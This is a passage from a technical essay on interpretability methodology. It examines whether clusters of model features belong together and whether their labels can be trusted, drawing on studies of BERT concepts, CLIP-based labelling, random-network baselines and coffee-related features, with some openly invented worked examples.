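Switching off the whole group gives the same result in each case, but only the first row is consistent with all four features doing one job. Even in that row, one feature might identify Texas while another makes the model answer with a city. Removing either would lower the probability of "Austin" because both steps are necessary for that answer.

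### Testing the members one by one

A better test would measure the members' causal similarity by switching off each one separately and comparing how the logits change for a fixed set of tokens, such as "Austin", "Texas", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". In the example above, switching off the feature that identifies Texas should make other states and their capitals more likely, while switching off the feature that promotes city names should make "Texas" more likely.

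Arora and colleagues formed the clusters from attribution profiles, which already contain estimates of these changes, so a fair test would need real interventions on new prompts. For example, intervening on the members of a Texas group while the model is asked for the governor of the state containing Dallas would show whether they still work together when the answer isn't a capital.

Switching off one feature at a time can miss features that back each other up. Suppose either of two Texas features is enough for the model to answer "Austin". Switching off only one doesn't change the answer, so both appear irrelevant. A researcher can detect this by switching off the whole group and then restoring one member at a time. Restoring either Texas feature would bring back the answer, while restoring a feature that doesn't contribute would not. For the cluster of 51 neurons, running both tests on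 every member would take 102 runs of the model per prompt.

Researchers also need to compare the effects of a group's members with those of features just outside it. If a member's effects resemble those of the nearest other cluster as much as those of its own, the boundary between the two clusters is arbitrary, even if switching off either cluster changes the model's answer. Researchers could then merge the clusters or leave the features between them out of both.

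## Can the label of a group be trusted?

A group whose members belong together can still have a misleading label. For instance, Arora and colleagues' cluster of 51 neurons had two names, and neither matched what the cluster seemed to do. People who read a circuit diagram usually see only the labels, so they are unlikely to notice when one is misleading.

Researchers use similarity to produce labels in three ways. They summarise what the members of a group have in common, choose the text closest to a feature in a space shared by text and images, or copy the label of the most similar labelled feature.

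### Summarising what the members share

A label that summarises what a group's members have in common can be wrong if it is based only on their strongest activations, or if the members have no common theme. The label also depends on which members the labeller sees. If they all come from the centre of the group, the label may not fit members near the edge.

The simplest way to label a group is to name it after its most common class. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) did this in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, after grouping images by an image classifier's internal activations. They then measured purity, the share of images that got the right name. A group of 40 daisies, 35 tulips and 25 roses would be labeled "daisy" and have a purity of 40%, so the label would be wrong for most of its images.

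Purity tends to rise as groups get smaller, and it reaches 100% when every image is its own group, so Nguyen and Kornblith also used a score that corrects for chance. When they trained the same kind of network again, the new groups scored about as well but contained very different sets of images. Even when the average score is good, a particular label may have no group to describe after the next training run.

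### Choosing the nearest text

For vision models, researchers can compare images with text directly using CLIP, a separate model trained to give an image and captions that describe it similar vectors. SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) takes the images that activate a feature most, averages their vectors from a model of this kind, and looks for the text whose vector is closest to the average. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a large set and uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each image. It then labels the neuron with the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's responses.

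The closest text in the list can still be a poor fit. Suppose a feature responds to foxes, but the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "car", whose cosines with the feature's average image are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.12. The label is "dog". If we add "fox" to the list and its cosine is 0.31, the label changes to "fox" although the feature is the same. Publishing the scores would at least show that "dog" scored only slightly higher than "cat".

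Averaging can also produce a label that is too broad. If half of a feature's images show beaches and half show forests, their average might be closest to "landscape", which also covers deserts and mountains. CLIP-Dissect doesn't average images, but both methods depend on what CLIP can distinguish. If CLIP can't distinguish two species of bird, neither method can correctly label a feature that responds to only one of them.

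### How a copied label drifts

A researcher who has good labels for some features can save work by giving each remaining feature the label of its most similar labelled neighbour. If the copied labels are then copied again, errors can build up, because similarity isn't transitive.

In an invented example, five features each respond equally to four topics. The topics' directions are at right angles to each other, so two features that share three topics have a cosine of 3/4. Someone labels feature 1 "hot drinks and what people put in them", and a program copies the label from each feature to the next whenever their cosine is at least 0.7.

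| Feature | Topics | Cosine with the previous feature | Cosine with feature 1 | Topics the label fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, tea, milk, sugar | – | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | tea, milk, sugar, flour | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | milk, sugar, flour, eggs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | sugar, flour, eggs, yeast | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | flour, eggs, yeast, ovens | 0.75 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Every copy passes the threshold, but the label is wrong for feature 5, which is about baking. If the program copied labels only from features that a person had labelled, it would stop at feature 2, because feature 3 has a cosine of only 0.5 with feature 1. The program would need a record of where each label came from. Feature 2's label would still be partly wrong, because it doesn't fit one of that feature's topics.

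### What people made of BERT's clusters

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers looked for concepts by clustering a model's activations directly. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues had people label such clusters in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took about 210,000 words in context from news articles, clustered BERT's final-layer activations for them into 1,000 groups, and picked 279 groups at random. Three annotators saw the words in each group and the sentences they came from, then decided whether the group was meaningful and, if so, what to call it. A further step settled disagreements.

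The final verdict was that 243 of the 279 groups (87.1%) were meaningful. A group counted as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic relation, from a common prefix to being names of ice-hockey teams. Dalvi and colleagues don't compare the 87.1% with a result for random groups of words, so we can't tell how many of those would have passed.

To measure agreement, the team used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

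κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator's answer on whether a group was meaningful with the final verdict, and the two matched 91.7% of the time on average. If everyone answers "yes" 87.1% of the time, chance alone would produce 77.5% agreement (0.871² + 0.129²). This gives a kappa of about 0.63, close to the 0.61 they report. But each annotator had helped to decide the final verdict, so agreement between the annotators themselves may have been lower.

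The annotators also judged whether each group would still be meaningful if merged with the nearest group in the cluster hierarchy, such as American rock bands with British ones. They said yes for 142 of 187 groups (75.9%). In most cases, a coarser clustering would also have produced a group that people could name, so a sensible label is weak evidence that the boundary is in the right place.

One label shows how an item can get into the wrong category. A group labelled as feminine roles contained "Granny", "Nanny" and "Maid", along with "housekeeping" from a sentence praising welfare staff for good housekeeping. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates the word with women, even where the sentence gives no hint of anyone's sex. But "housekeeping" may be there because it resembles "housekeeper", which is also in the group. The label fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule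 out the second.

Dalvi and colleagues then copied their labels to new text by similarity. They first gave each new word the label of the group with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate because the groups had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the annotated groups did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. They used it to label almost a million words, accepting only assignments with a confidence above 0.97.

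### Comparing algorithms without annotators

Their clustering method needed too much memory for larger datasets. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared it with k-means and the Leaders algorithm, which merges nearby words in a single pass before clustering. They replaced the annotators with existing linguistic tags, such as "plural noun" and "past-tense verb". They measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words had the same tag, and coverage, the share of tags with at least one such cluster. The table shows their results for parts of speech in BERT's last layer.

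| Method | Words clustered | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-means needed about 14 GB of memory on the full data, while the original method needed 450 GB on roughly a quarter of it. Hawasly and colleagues first trained BERT further on the same tags, which made its activations line up with them. The scores therefore compare the algorithms under favourable conditions and don't show how well clusters from an ordinary model match human categories. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, which had no such training, alignment was 27.5%.

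Coverage is also less demanding than it sounds. Under the paper's formula, a cluster of six different past-tense verbs covers "past-tense verb", even if thousands of other past-tense verbs are in mixed clusters. Neither score measures whether a cluster contains most of the words its label describes.

Later work has mostly changed who writes the labels or how the groups are formed. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o labelled clusters from models of computer code, and human annotators rated 95.8% of the labels acceptable when the prompts were tailored to the task. Accepting a label is easier than writing the same one independently, so this figure can't be compared with agreement between people who write their own labels. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces clustering with a learned set of concept vectors, but it still illustrates each concept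 with a cloud of its 100 most frequent words, so readers have to infer what the words have in common.

### One neuron, three meanings

A label can fit all the examples its writer saw and still fail on other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, several were about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each set suggests a clear label that is wrong for the other two.

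To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took sets of ten sentences from a pool of about 625,000, drawn from four sources. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activation space, or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
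|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns in their top examples, so such a pattern isn't evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

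Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a subject. The four sources also lie in different regions, so each has different sentences at its far edge. Unusual sentences made the effect stronger, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of that source's top activations. The effect persisted after the team removed the unusual sentences. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, while another found 1.6.

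For about 1.9% of the pairs of words and neurons the team checked, the word became steadily more or less common with rising activation in each of the four sources. This would almost never happen by chance, so the study doesn't show that all directions are meaningless. These patterns are visible over the whole range of activation, but a reader may miss them in the ten sentences with the highest activation.

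*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this illusion may be less of a problem for neurons that promote one particular next word, since they are more likely to behave consistently. The paper also takes each neuron's examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

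Sparse autoencoder features do somewhat better on a related test. Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions both on random fragments of text and on a mixture of random and top-activating fragments. The scores were much lower on random fragments alone, so part of a typical score comes from the easiest examples. The features still beat the baselines, especially in early layers. In the residual stream, single neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions, as in BERT.

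### Labels for an untrained network

A random direction in a trained model can still benefit from what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many of these settings, the automatic explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models.

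Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one word, and a language model can describe that feature correctly. The description reflects the input text, not anything the model learned in training. The same applies to groups. If features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could come from an untrained network, a good label for the pair doesn't show that the trained model uses a concept of weekdays.

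*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison, with more mixed results. Explanations for a trained Pythia model scored only slightly higher than those for a random one. But the trained model's features did much better on most measures that use known categories, including sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a property of the text. These measures can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones, but explanation scores do so poorly. Many features in Gerasimov and colleagues' random copy of GPT-2 also had descriptions that scored well. Heap and colleagues don't reject explanation scores altogether, but recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

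### Five features for coffee

Even in a trained model, labels may not distinguish similar features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's best-known demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available dictionaries. Some clearly succeeded. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

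The same layer had four more features with labels about coffee. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well, then measured how active all five features were on those terms. If the labels distinguish the features, each feature should be the most active one on the ten terms chosen for it.

| Label the terms were chosen for | Activity of that feature | Most active feature |
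|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | The same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | The same feature |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

Only two of the five features ranked first for their own terms. Random guessing would get one right on average, and two or more right about 26% of the time if the five results were independent. The labels therefore did little to distinguish these features, though a test with so few terms can't show that the labels carry no information.

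Part of the problem was that the terms had no context. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". It seems to respond to whatever someone is drinking, which is a clear category, but the label describes typical examples instead of the rule. A second feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin" because both words contain the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

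Two other features, in different layers, have exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but all three behave differently. Grouping features by label would put them together. Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how common such errors are.

### Confirming a label with its own evidence

Suppose someone reads five members of a group, notices that all five are about food, and labels the group "food". If a language model then rates the label against the same five members, the check can't fail, because the label was based on them.

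A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen with a group that has nothing in common. Imagine 200 possible labels, each of which fits any given feature with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The chance that one of them fits all five features in a random group is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But a labeller can choose from all 200, so the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)²⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

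For nearly four in ten random groups, someone could find a label that fits every member, even though each of these labels would fit only 30% of new features.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this risk for a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model. If tags occur together because of their wording, not their meaning, the group can still get a fluent name, and a language model that sees the same evidence may approve it, although no person would have arrived at the concept. By contrast, *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) suggests using language models both to create clusters and to validate them. In its tests, ChatGPT interpreted clusters about as well as human reviewers or better, but it often failed to notice when a cluster was based on a style of writing, such as the use of emojis. It would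 probably miss this again if it also validated the labels.

Statistical tests have a similar problem. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) shows that when researchers cluster their data and then use an ordinary test to check whether two of the clusters have different averages, the test finds a difference even if there is only one population. The test assumes that they chose the groups before seeing the data, but clustering forms the groups by separating data points that differ.

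For example, if we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve and split them into a lower and an upper half, the averages of the halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so the averages differ by about 13 standard errors, and about two are enough for significance at the 5% level. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will give one almost every time when the groups are made this way.

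Splitting the data doesn't necessarily help. If we find the groups in one half of the data and then assign the other half to them by position, the new members of different groups will also differ in position. Gao, Bien and Witten compare the observed difference only with the differences we would expect in data that produced the same clusters. Their method gives exact results for several kinds of hierarchical clustering, but it assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, and decoder vectors may not. For features, evidence that played no part in the clustering, such as activity on new text, is often easier to use.

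### Checks that a bad label can fail

A researcher should at least test a label on members and passages that weren't used to write it. Testing on new passages shows whether the label fits the original members more widely, and testing on new members shows whether it describes the group. The passages should cover the whole range of activation. They should also come from several kinds of text, since the label for neuron 221 would have passed a test on new Quora questions.

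The counterexamples should include near misses, such as passages from neighbouring groups. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) does this for 64 clusters of texts. For each cluster, it gave a language model the texts closest to the centre and some from neighbouring clusters, and asked for a title, a description and rules for what to include and exclude. A model then used the full list of labels to assign held-out texts to clusters, and was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. The labels clearly carry information, but the model still made many errors, either because the labels were too vague or because the clusters overlap. Listing which clusters the model confused would help to identify the cause.

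Researchers can also have someone label the evidence without knowing how it was grouped. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares its automatic labels with names that people wrote independently. Researchers could instead label each feature separately, before any grouping, and then check whether labels agree more within groups than between neighbouring groups. Mixing in random groups, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, shows how often people find a pattern where there is none.

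The results should include at least two scores. Coverage is the share of the group's own passages that fit the label, and exclusion is the share of other passages that don't. Suppose a group has eight features, seven for the days of the week and one for "yesterday", like the group that HDBSCAN found. A researcher collects five new passages for each feature, 40 random passages on which the group is inactive, and 40 near-miss passages from groups for months, holidays and times of day. A judge sees one passage at a time and decides whether it fits each label. The results below are invented.

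| Label | Coverage | Exclusion, random passages | Exclusion, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 40/40 (100%) | 38/40 (95%) | 6/40 (15%) |
| Days of the week | 36/40 (90%) | 40/40 (100%) | 36/40 (90%) |
| Monday | 5/40 (13%) | 40/40 (100%) | 40/40 (100%) |

If the researcher averages coverage and exclusion using only random passages, "dates and times" scores highest at 97.5%, ahead of "days of the week" at 95%. With near misses, "dates and times" falls to 57.5%, while "days of the week" still gets 90%. "Monday" gets about 56%, nearly the same as "dates and times", although one label is much too narrow and the other much too broad. The average doesn't show that difference, so the researcher should publish both the coverage and exclusion scores.

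Researchers should also measure coverage separately for each feature. In this example, "days of the week" fits all 35 passages for the seven weekday features but only one of the five for "yesterday", and that passage happens to mention Tuesday. The researcher can remove "yesterday" from the group or look for a label that includes it, such as "words that pick out a particular day". The researcher would have to test a new label on new passages, having chosen it after seeing these results.

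A label can score well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages and still be a poor predictor of when a group is active. "Dates and times" fits every passage in which this group is active and only 5% of the random passages in which it isn't. But if the group is active in 1% of all passages, the label fits about five inactive passages for every active one. In the extreme case from the coffee study, a feature labelled as references to climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Someone who tested that label only on passages about climate change would find the feature active in all of them.
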